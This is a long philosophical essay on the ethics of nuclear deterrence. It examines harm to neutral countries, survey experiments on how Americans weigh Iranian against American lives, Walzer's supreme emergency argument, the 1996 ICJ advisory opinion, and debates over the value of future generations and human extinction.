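A nuclear war that caused a famine abroad would be much more like the poison than the vaccine. People in distant countries would starve because smoke from the cities the belligerents burned had ruined the harvest. The states that fought the war would be like the government that sprayed the marsh, even if they had never wanted to harm anyone outside the war. A grain-exporting country that stayed out of the war and kept its grain for its own people would be like the government that bought the vaccine.

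A nuclear posture, though, is a set of weapons, plans and threats that a state may keep for decades without a war. It is more like a tank of poison on the border. The government hopes never to release the poison, but announces that it will if the neighbour invades, and accepts a small chance that the tank will leak. The tank may even make the downwind villagers safer, if it prevents a war in which they would have died.

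I think this last point is the best defence of the tank, but a government that uses it has already accepted premise 4. It is justifying the tank by the benefit to the villagers as well as to its own citizens, so it must also count the harm a leak would do to the villagers. The defence also depends on whether the tank makes the villagers safer. If it makes them less safe, the government is endangering them to protect its own people, and it cannot claim to be only declining to help. Whether it may do this without their agreement when the chance of a leak is small is a further question about consent to risk.

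How closely a posture resembles the poison case also depends on its targets. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that states should threaten an enemy's forces and leaders but never its population, even in reprisal for an attack on their own cities. He writes that civilians do not lose their rights merely because their state broke the law. He admits that under his policy, an enemy that fears for its weapons or leaders might strike first. The policy might also reduce the harm to third parties, because fewer cities would burn.

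If enemy civilians keep their rights, people in uninvolved countries must keep theirs too. Sagan describes a secret war game held under President Obama in which Russia fired a nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltics. One group of officials chose to retaliate against Russian forces with conventional weapons. A more senior group preferred to use nuclear weapons against military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the first group had the better strategy. The second group's choice would have punished Belarusians for a Russian decision and could easily have killed civilians.

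### How strongly people favour their compatriots

By 2015, Americans had become much less sure that bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki was right, and some scholars took this to mean that the public had developed a strong aversion to nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested that idea by giving a representative sample of Americans, in July 2015, an invented news story that recreated the choice of 1945 (Stanford News, 2017). In the story, Iran has attacked an American warship, and Congress has declared war. The president can send troops on to Tehran, which will probably kill another 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city in the hope of ending the war. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

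In Preble's (2017) summary of the results, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, respondents on balance preferred the bombing to the ground war when the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, but preferred the ground war when the bombing would kill 2 million. At least 59 per cent, however, said they would support the president if he ordered the strike, even if they preferred the other option.

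If respondents had weighed only the deaths named in the story, those who preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 Americans would have to have given an Iranian less than a fifth of the weight of an American, and those who preferred to kill 2 million, less than a hundredth. But many respondents were thinking about more than the numbers. Sagan and Valentino also offered a peace deal that would end the war without the invasion or the bomb and let Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, keep a spiritual role without political power. The deal was chosen by 41.1 per cent, but 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike. Some explained their support for mass killing in terms of hatred or revenge, including one who wrote, "Kill the cockroaches."

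*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger experiment with the same scenario. Its 2,957 participants were American adults from a paid online panel, split about evenly between men and women and between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000, and gave one group no number. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Participants became more willing to use the bomb as the expected American losses rose, but support was significant even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths, and would kill 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers, would have to give an Iranian less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of an American.

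Participants probably had no fixed weight in mind, though. In one version the bomb reduced expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. It saved 8,000 soldiers in both, but fewer participants supported it in the second. The researchers also found that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands might accept it as a lesser evil if they saw it next to one that would kill millions. Supporters of the death penalty and other harsh domestic policies were more likely to favour the bomb, which again suggests that many people wanted to punish Iran.

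Other experiments covered accidental deaths in conventional war. In *Weighing Lives in War* (2020), Sagan and Valentino described a fictional American operation in Afghanistan. Respondents accepted the deaths of foreign civilians much more readily than those of American civilians, and were less willing to risk soldiers' lives to protect foreigners. They also accepted the deaths of Afghans more readily than those of people from a neutral country such as India. This matters for third parties because it suggests that some of the apparent indifference to foreigners is hostility to the enemy's population.

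There is also evidence that Americans care about foreign civilians. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that most would risk some American soldiers' lives to prevent a larger number of accidental civilian deaths abroad, although they strongly favoured their own soldiers. Roblin, a scholar whose work Inkstick describes, argues that concern for the foreign victims of American wars comes from innate moral intuitions. He points out that support for the Iraq war fell sharply in 2004 after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

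The United States and Israel started a real war with Iran in February 2026. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians, and 62 per cent opposed a ground invasion. This does not refute the earlier experiments, because Iran had started the war in those scenarios and the survey did not ask people to choose between Iranian civilians and thousands of American soldiers. Preble had suggested in 2017 that Americans might be less willing to bomb civilians if their own country had struck first.

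These findings help predict what voters would tolerate, and they suggest that public opinion might not stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons against a hated enemy, but they don't establish whether he would be right to do so. Many respondents in *Weighing Lives in War* recognised that it was morally problematic to value compatriots so much more than foreigners, but did it anyway. Nobody surveyed Iranians, who could have favoured their own compatriots with equal conviction.

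Kennan's argument does not give a president a mandate to act on these opinions either. He said that a government should serve its people's interests, not their moral impulses, and a desire to make Iranians suffer is such an impulse. A president who destroyed an Iranian city to satisfy it, when an available peace deal would have saved the same American soldiers, would be failing as the American people's agent even if Iranian deaths were given no weight.

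## Whether the survival of one state can justify risking everyone

Most defenders of national partiality would not let a government poison a thousand foreigners to save a thousand of its own citizens, but some would hesitate if the alternative was the end of the country. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer defended an exception for this case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that soldiers may not normally aim at civilians, however much they would gain by it. But in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, a government may order such attacks if it has no other way to save its community.

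### Britain in 1940

Walzer held that a country may bomb civilians only if the danger it faces is close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. This rules out bombing by a country that is about to lose a border province, because the danger is not horrifying enough, and by one that expects a genocidal neighbour to be strong enough to attack in twenty years, because the danger is not close.

Walzer's main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. A Nazi victory would have meant slavery or massacre for whole peoples, and no other great power was fighting Germany. Bombers were Britain's only means of seriously damaging Germany itself, but they could not aim accurately at night. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. A city was the smallest thing they could reliably hit, so the government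 bombed cities. Walzer concluded, with some hesitation, that this was permissible while Britain had no other way to avoid defeat. By 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and bombing cities was no longer the only way. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that, and Walzer condemned the later raids.

Walzer thought even the early raids wronged German civilians, who still had a right not to be attacked. In his view, leaders who override that right are guilty even if they had to do it. After the war, Britain conspicuously failed to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and Walzer saw some value in that.

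A man whose life is in danger may not kill a bystander to save himself, so Walzer had to explain why a community may. He doubted that it was a matter of numbers, because a large nation would then have more right to kill civilians than a small one. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he appealed to Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. People inherit a way of life and expect to pass it on, so an enemy who destroys their community takes more from them than their lives. Walzer thought this was the greatest loss anyone could imagine, apart from the destruction of humanity.

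### The argument for deterrence

Walzer extended the doctrine to nuclear weapons, writing that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." He thought it immoral to threaten to kill millions of civilians, but also that a state with a nuclear-armed enemy might have no other protection against destruction or blackmail. His argument has four premises, lettered to distinguish them from the four premises for counting everyone.

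A. A community that has lasted for generations has a value beyond the lives of its present members.

When an enemy is about to destroy a community, its leaders may violate the rights of innocent people if nothing else will save it.

C. A state with a nuclear-armed enemy is always in that danger.

D. Nothing except the threat of nuclear retaliation will protect it.

Therefore its leaders may threaten nuclear retaliation, even though carrying out the threat would kill millions of innocent people.

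The innocent people in Walzer's example were German civilians. Nobody in 1940 thought that bombing Hamburg could cause famine in Peru or end humanity. Anyone who uses his argument to justify nuclear deterrence must also show that a community may save itself by endangering people outside the conflict and all later generations.

Premise A has some intuitive support. A conqueror might kill nobody but ban a people's language, close its schools and scatter its families across a continent, until no grandchild remembers what the country was. Many would say that something of great value had been lost, even though everyone lived a normal lifespan. A sceptic can answer that the whole loss falls on particular people, such as the parents who could not pass on their language. Walzer himself did not want to treat the community as something above its members, and his argument may not require this, as long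 as the loss is much worse than one would judge from the number of deaths.

However, a community can outlive its state. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and regained independence in 1918, and Poles still spoke Polish. Czechoslovakia dissolved itself at the end of 1992 without ending anyone's way of life. A government that says its survival is at stake may therefore face a danger that doesn't meet Walzer's second condition. Conquest by the Nazis would have met it, because they meant to destroy the Polish nation.

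Critics of premise B ask whether an enemy could use it too, a question the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*. Walzer reserves the supreme emergency exception for countries fighting a just war, but governments usually believe their own wars are just. Bellamy (2004) objects in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that leaders do not need the exception. The ordinary rules already let them attack a military target even if civilians nearby will die, as long as the deaths are not out of proportion to the military gain. In a desperate war, that gain may be very large. These rules would have allowed Britain to aim at factories and accept heavy civilian losses, though Walzer could reply that British crews could not find the factories.

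*Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exception as narrow and consistent with the value Walzer places on political community. The exception was narrow in Britain's case, where it lasted about two years. Whether it stays narrow when a government applies it to deterrence depends on premise C.

### Can an emergency be permanent?

A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour, but that doesn't mean an attack is about to come. A man whose neighbour owns a gun is in less immediate danger than a man whose neighbour is pointing one at him, even if the first neighbour could fetch his gun in a minute. If a danger counts as close whenever it could arrive quickly, Walzer's first condition excludes almost nothing between nuclear-armed enemies, and an exception meant for a few terrible months becomes the rule for decades.

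Walzer could answer that a state cannot build a deterrent in the half hour after its enemy launches, so if it may threaten retaliation in the emergency, it must be allowed to prepare beforehand. This is a good reason to keep some weapons in peacetime, but Walzer would be giving up the claim that peacetime is an emergency. The answer also does not show that the state may carry out its threat. Once the enemy's missiles have destroyed the community, retaliation cannot save it, so premise B no longer applies.

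He also wrote that governments permitted to rely on deterrence must look for ways out of it, and must even take risks to do so. So a government that treats its arsenal as permanent and turns down a reasonably safe chance to reduce the danger cannot claim his support.

### One community or all of them

If a shared past and a hoped-for future make one community valuable, they make others valuable too. A war that destroyed humanity would end every community, including the one its leaders were trying to save.

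Suppose a policy lowers the chance of losing a state's own community by *p*, but raises the chance of losing every community by *q*. Leaders who care only about their own community should accept the policy whenever *p* is greater than *q*. If they counted each of the 193 United Nations member states as one community and gave them all equal weight, *p* would have to be more than 193 times *q*. With *q* at 1 in 10,000, the policy would have to lower the chance of losing their own community by nearly 2 percentage points. Even if they gave each foreign community only a tenth of the weight of their own, *p* would have to be about 20 times *q*.

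Walzer would distrust this sum, since he refused to let a nation's size determine what it may do. But the difficulty arises in his own account even without adding up communities, because he held that only the destruction of humanity is worse than the destruction of a community. Burke's partnership makes the difficulty worse because it includes the unborn. Leaders who risk human extinction to preserve a way of life risk leaving no one to inherit or remember it. Morgenthau had the same worry about dying for one's country, that no one would be left to remember.

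The best reply on Walzer's behalf is that the threat may make outsiders safer too by preventing a war, which was also the argument for the tank of poison on the border. And disarming one state would still leave humanity in danger, because its enemy would have thousands of weapons.

If the reply is right about the facts, deterrence does not sacrifice humanity for one nation, but then the special value of one community does little to justify it. The reply also doesn't cover policies that make one nation safer while raising the risk to humanity, such as a larger arsenal that frightens an enemy into putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Walzer's ranking of the two losses counts against such a policy unless the danger to the nation is much more likely than the danger to humanity.

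### The advisory opinion of 1996

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, has faced the same conflict. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court responded in 1996 with *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an advisory opinion, which states the law but does not bind any country.

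The Court wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". The weapons could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem, and radiation could damage the food, seas and health of future generations. One judge later recalled in SGI Quarterly that a lawyer had asked the Court what people today would say if Stone Age man had damaged the environment so badly that it still affected us 25,000 years later.

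The Court held that it had to consider these effects, including the harm to later generations, when it applied the law of war, but it did not say how much weight to give them. Some states argued that a nuclear war was so likely to escalate that no use of the weapons could be a proportionate response to an attack. The Court declined to estimate the risk and said only that states must bear it in mind.

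The Court was equally cautious about neutral countries. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had argued that the law of neutrality protects them from damage even when the weapon explodes inside a country at war. A famine caused by smoke from distant cities would be such damage. The Court agreed that neutrality applies whatever weapons are used, but did not decide whether it forbids weapons whose effects cross borders.

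The Court said in paragraph 2E, its central finding, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not "conclude definitively" whether they would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. Its main reasons for leaving that question open were that every state has a fundamental right to survival and that many states had relied on deterrence for years. The Court also complained that none of the governments defending limited nuclear strikes had said exactly when one would be justified, or shown that it would not lead to an all-out war.

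The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and it passed on the president's casting vote. The tie exaggerates their disagreement, because they had to vote on its two parts together. Three of the seven opponents had also rejected the Court's finding that there is no universal ban on nuclear weapons. Weiss (1997), in *Notes on a Misunderstood Decision*, therefore reads the result as effectively ten to four in favour of general illegality.

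### How the judges read the gap

Judge Shahabuddeen wrote in his dissenting opinion that a state must be able to defend itself but must not imperil the human species in doing so. If it cannot do both, he asked, "which side should give way?" He thought the Court could and should have answered that question.

Judge Gilbert Guillaume gave the most weight to the state. According to the United Nations' summary of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that international law cannot take away a state's right to use nuclear weapons if they are its last means of survival. He voted against paragraph 2E because he thought it implied this without saying so openly. He reasoned that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, so the Court had in effect recognised deterrence as lawful.

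The Court's president drew the opposite conclusion from the same silence. *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (Bedjaoui, 1996) denied that the Court had implied that using nuclear weapons for a state's survival could be lawful. The Court had found the law uncertain, and states could not treat uncertainty as permission. Bedjaoui accepted that a state's right to survival is fundamental. But one state's use of nuclear weapons could escalate until it endangered all mankind, so he thought it would be "quite foolhardy" to put that state's survival first without hesitation. His reading is closer to the text, since the Court declined to call such use either lawful or unlawful.

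Fleischhauer (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, called the conflict between self-defence and the humanitarian rules of war a "terrible dilemma". He held that the two have equal rank, so neither should simply override the other. A state facing destruction could therefore use nuclear weapons as a last resort, if it also met every other condition of lawful self-defence, including proportionality. This is close to Walzer's doctrine, except that Walzer thought the leaders would still be guilty of wrongdoing.

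*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) argues that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in all circumstances. Weeramantry objected to the word "generally" in the International Court of Justice's opinion because it could let a nation judge its own case. He argued that the laws of war apply to a state that uses nuclear weapons even in self-defense, and he thought no nuclear weapon could satisfy those laws. He added that no credible legal system could permit an act that might destroy the civilization that system belongs to.

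The suicide-club argument is persuasive about a war that could end civilization, but less so about the British government's example of a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, unless such a strike would probably escalate. Weeramantry needed his other arguments to rule out every use of nuclear weapons. One was that radiation counts as poison, which the laws of war have long banned, but the Court had rejected that claim.

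The American judge Stephen Schwebel was much more favorable to deterrence. He thought Iraq might have refrained from using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because it believed it faced a nuclear threat, and he considered such a threat lawful and desirable. But he could not accept that nuclear weapons could lawfully be used on a scale that could kill many millions indiscriminately and leave much or all of the earth uninhabitable.

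His limit creates a problem for the threat of all-out retaliation. Walzer could defend that threat while condemning the act because he believed the threat would prevent it. The Court, however, held that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be, and noted that no government had argued otherwise. If Schwebel was right about the largest attacks, states may not threaten them either, even to save themselves. The Court did not draw this conclusion. It left the legality of deterrence open and held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

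## Whether people not yet born count

The International Court of Justice did not settle how much weight to give harm to later generations. Under Premise 3, losses to everyone affected by humanity's destruction count, whenever those people live. A nuclear war could ruin the world for people born later, or it could prevent anyone from being born. Many people think it would be wrong to leave their descendants a poisoned country, but doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. Defending the premise therefore requires separate arguments about damage and extinction.

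### Harming people who will be born later

The date of someone's birth makes little difference to whether others may injure her. In *The Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a landowner who leaves a man-trap on his land. Ten years later, it maims a five-year-old child. The landowner is to blame even though the child did not exist when he left the trap. Rendall makes the same point with a terrorist whose time bomb kills a dozen children eighty years later, when the terrorist is dead.

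Parfit also noticed a complication, which philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large public policies affect who meets whom and when couples conceive, so they change who is born.

Suppose that in 2030 a government must choose between keeping a large nuclear arsenal and relying on conventional forces. Conventional defence would need conscripts, so a young man who would otherwise have married a neighbour would marry someone he met near his barracks and have different children. Changes like this would spread, and after several generations nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The government keeps the arsenal. In 2180 there is a war, and in 2200 a girl called Ana is born in a country with poor harvests and contaminated rivers.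 Her life is hard, but she is glad to have it. If the government had given up the arsenal in 2030, she would never have existed, so its decision was not worse for her. The same is true of everyone else born after the war.

It would be strange to conclude that the government had done nothing wrong. Rendall thinks the best reply is that this conclusion violates basic moral intuitions, because the same reasoning would imply that using up the world's resources harms nobody in the far future. He adds that Ana could blame the government if her life were not worth living.

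A more constructive reply is to compare lives without asking whose they are. If the people alive in 2200 will live much worse than the people who would otherwise have been alive then, that is a reason against the policy, even though it made no individual worse off. Philosophers call such reasons *impersonal*. Anyone who accepts them can keep premise 3 for cases of damage, as long as "their loss" means the difference between the lives people will have and the lives others could have had in their place. But this reply does not yet cover a future with no people.

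### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that peace is best and that the war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is larger than the difference between the two wars.

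With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99 per cent of them would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Extinction would add only those 80 million deaths. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between that war and extinction. He thought the second difference was greater because he cared most about the future humanity would lose (Schubert, 2018, *Psychology of existential risk*).

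That future could contain 10 million billion lives by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, more than a million for each person now alive. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, even a small chance of extinction outweighs almost everything else. The guesses by Ord and by the president of NTI implied that a nuclear war would have about a 1 in 400 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by Bostrom's number gives an expected loss of 25 trillion lives, nearly five thousand times the 5.3 billion people without food in the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated. These numbers are very uncertain, but even if the expected loss were a hundred times smaller, it would still be far more than 5.3 billion.

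### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about most people. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. This also raised the additional deaths between the second and third outcomes from 1 to 20 per cent of humanity, which should, if anything, have made more people choose that difference as the greater one.

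Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, people became sterile and nobody died. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and in a fourth they were told that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The table gives the percentage who thought the last step, to extinction, was the larger one.

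| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or 100 per cent of people die | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| 80 or 100 per cent of zebras die | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| 80 or 100 per cent of people become sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| People die, and survival leads to a very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

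The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Each person saw only one version of the question. In the British and American samples, every difference from the plain question was statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation.

Parfit correctly predicted what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, and might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought more carefully. In the two general samples, people who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad. But half of the British participants and more than half of the Americans who read the reminder about the long-term future thought the first step was larger. They may simply have believed that eight in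 ten people dying is worse than an empty future. In the two general samples, a clear majority chose the last step only in the version that described a wonderful future. In a separate study, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70 per cent of a smaller Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. About a quarter of the Americans thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Yet when another group ranked eight issues for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

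The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority. Chinese participants gave 15 and 40 per cent. To try to change people's minds, Coleman and colleagues asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it came first, and then asked the same question about everyone on earth. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants did not rank preventing extinction any higher against health care or education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not raise its priority either.

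A government that acted as if the future outweighed everything else would therefore go well beyond what its citizens want. This is a political difficulty for premise 3, but it does not settle whether the citizens are right.

### McMahan on domination and extinction

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead". In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan objected that this question was too narrow, since it was usually about what one person or one country would prefer. As part of a larger case against deterrence, he compared how nuclear war and Soviet domination would affect everyone, including people not yet born. His central claim was that ensuring that future generations exist matters much more than sparing them Soviet rule.

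His opponents could use concern for descendants to argue for deterrence. They could say that descendants would live without freedom if the Soviet Union won, but would never exist, and so would lose nothing, if a nuclear war ended humanity. On this argument, only a Soviet victory would be bad for descendants, so the West should risk the war for their sake.

McMahan replied that Soviet rule would also change who was born. Eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to it, and if their lives were worth living, they could not say that it had made them worse off. The opponent therefore cannot appeal to their interests. He can say that free lives are better than unfree ones, whoever lives them, but then he has to explain why no lives at all would be better than unfree lives worth living. McMahan added that Soviet domination would not last forever, and the Soviet Union in fact lasted another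 five years.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction would be better for the unborn than conquest, but it does not show that extinction would be bad. Someone could want whoever is born to live well without caring whether anyone is born, just as a teacher can want her pupils to learn without wanting a larger class.

To deal with this, McMahan started from the nearly universal view that it would be wrong, other things being equal, to have a child whose life would be so miserable that it was not worth living. He thought the most plausible explanation is that starting such a life would be bad for the child. If so, starting a good life must benefit the person who lives it. Most people accept that there is some moral reason to benefit others, so there is some reason to bring people with good lives into existence, and strong reason not to prevent billions of them from existing.

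One can resist this by arguing that we have reason not to harm people but no reason to benefit them. McMahan thought that went too far, because it would then be acceptable to let everyone's quality of life fall sharply, even if preventing it required no sacrifice, as long as people only lost happiness and did not suffer. One can also argue that failing to create a happy person is only an omission. McMahan answered that this excuses the failure only if omissions are almost never wrong, and then it would also be acceptable to let a stranger come to harm. The excuse would also hardly apply to a government that ended humanity in a nuclear war, because fighting a war is an act.

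McMahan took most seriously the view that only effects on actual people matter. He called it the Complainant Requirement, under which an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone for whom it is bad or worse. This distinguishes conceiving a miserable child, who will exist and can complain, from not conceiving a happy child, who will never exist to complain.

McMahan's counterexample to the Complainant Requirement is a choice between two social policies. The first gives present people small benefits but permanently lowers the quality of life in the distant future, though lives then are still worth living. The second gives present people no such benefits and keeps the quality of life high indefinitely. The choice changes who is born, so nobody in the distant future can complain about the first policy, and present people gain from it. The Requirement therefore permits the first policy.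 Most people would think choosing it is wrong, and if they are right, the Requirement is false.

The counterexample works against the Requirement as McMahan stated it, but a critic can adopt the weaker principle that when people will exist whichever option we choose, we should choose the one in which they live better. The first policy is wrong under this principle, and so is the decision that led to Ana's hard life. The principle doesn't apply to extinction, because one of the options then contains no future people to compare. The critic would still have to explain why starting a good life, if it is a benefit, gives nobody any reason to start one. McMahan knew of no satisfactory explanation and accepted his conclusion "by default". This makes his conclusion reasonable, but someone may still find the missing explanation.

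McMahan also saw that the benefits of existence are not the only reason to prevent extinction. Suppose humanity could settle a second planet and double the number of people who will ever live. Declining would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If only those lost benefits mattered, the two would be equally bad, but almost nobody thinks they are. He explained that extinction is worse because it would also end the development of human culture and take much of the meaning out of the lives of people who saw it coming.

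Giving value to extra lives could also lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. McMahan avoided this by treating quality and quantity as separate values. He suggested that below a certain quality of life, no increase in numbers could make up for a further decline, though he called this only a crude sketch. His approach would also weaken the calculation based on Bostrom's number, since the value of the future would no longer depend on its size alone.

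Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine how much the case against extinction depends on adding up lives. Survival could also be very important to someone who judges a world by its average welfare. In their example of ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1, this person would rather raise all of them to 2 than create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5, so the number of future lives seems to matter much less. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the average should include everyone who has ever lived, perhaps including animals. So many have lived that helping ten billion people barely changes the average, while an enormous future population could raise it a lot if its members lived better than their predecessors. However, the number of creatures that lived in the past is an odd reason to prevent a war that could not affect them.

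### Reasons that do not add up future lives

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell asked readers to imagine a substance that made everyone sterile but did no other harm. Nobody would die sooner, but the species would end. Schell used the case to separate two losses that a nuclear war would cause together, the deaths of the living and the absence of all later generations. He thought the first was so overwhelming that people failed to notice the second. The sterilisation question that Schubert and colleagues asked separates the two losses in the same way, and it doubled the share of British participants who thought extinction was uniquely bad.

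According to The New Republic, "The Second Death", the middle essay of Schell's book, claims that nuclear weapons threaten the past as well as the future, because nobody would be left to remember what anyone had done. This resembles Morgenthau's point about Achilles and Priam, and it shows that extinction would differ in kind from a very large number of deaths. But it does not explain why the absence of future generations is a loss if nobody suffers it. A sceptic could say that the sterilised world is sad only for the people growing old in it.

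Schell went further and argued that the stake is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". On his view a possibility of extinction is morally the same as a certainty, and humanity has no right to gamble. This would leave a government with no basis for deciding whether to disarm. Disarming might also lead to a war that ended humanity, for instance if a rival secretly rearmed, so both options would carry an infinite expected loss. The government could compare them only by asking which chance of extinction is smaller, but on Schell's argument all such chances count the same.

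The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) starts from what people now alive care about. The "afterlife" of the title is the life of other people after one's own death. Scheffler asked readers to suppose that they would live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after they died. He also used the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. He thought that many activities would come to seem pointless, such as cancer research and perhaps even composing music, whose value does not obviously depend on the future. He inferred that people's confidence in the value of their own lives depends, more than they realise, on strangers living after them.

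McMahan had made a similar suggestion in 1986 and observed that it appeals to the interests of existing people. It is therefore a reason to think extinction would be bad for everyone now alive, and it gives even a selfish generation cause to care. But people would despair only if they knew extinction was coming. If a nuclear war killed everyone within a few months, few people would have time to find their work meaningless. The argument is also stronger for the next few generations than for distant ones, since a researcher may need successors in 2100 but not in the year 50,000. Scheffler himself thought our reaction showed that we value humanity's survival for more than its effect on our own experience, and that would apply with or without a warning.

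Contractualists judge an act by whether it could be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considered four objections to extinction and accepted two: that it would bring pain and early death to people then alive, and that it would cause them psychological harm. She did not accept the objection that extinction would prevent people from being born, because people who are never born cannot reject a principle. Nor did she accept the objection that it would end rational life and civilisation, because that loss is an objection only if it is bad for someone.

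On her account, a nuclear war would be wrong because it would kill and terrify billions of people, but there would be nothing wrong with everyone freely deciding not to have children. Her account also implies that a war that killed everyone would be only slightly worse than one that killed 99 per cent, which is how most participants in Schubert and colleagues' study saw it. A contractualist of this kind can still object, on behalf of everyone now alive, to risking either war.

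Johann Frick has defended a contractualist view of risk elsewhere, but *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) takes a different approach to extinction. He argued that humanity is valuable in itself and that sustaining it is the right way to respond to that value. He rejected the idea that we should ensure humanity's survival in order to have as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants it to survive but need not want as many speakers as possible. This answers McMahan's second-planet case, because humanity would survive without the second planet. Frick's account gives a reason to prevent extinction even if nobody would be worse off, but that reason does not get stronger as the number of future people increases, so the account alone does not determine how many present lives a given reduction in the risk would be worth.

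Nye also refuses to add up the interests of "centuries of unknown people". He thinks we owe future generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. In his 1986 book, he asked why the next generation should want only life. Rendall replied by asking whether Crusaders with nuclear weapons would have been entitled to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. Most people now would say no, although the Crusaders thought their cause at least as important as liberty. The example should make any generation less confident that its institutions are worth a risk to all later ones.

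Nye's standard is useful for people who will live after a war, since they would not have equal access to food or safety. It is harder to apply to extinction, because people who never exist do not have less access to anything than we do. The word "high" is also vague until someone specifies a period. A government can have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding war each year and still have a poor chance of avoiding it over several centuries.

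### Rendall's charge of exploitation

Some defenders of nuclear weapons call them a Faustian bargain because they make war less likely but far more destructive if it comes. Rendall objected in 2007 that Faust at least gave up his own soul. If the defenders are right, people alive now are less likely to die in a war, but later generations will suffer the consequences when deterrence fails.

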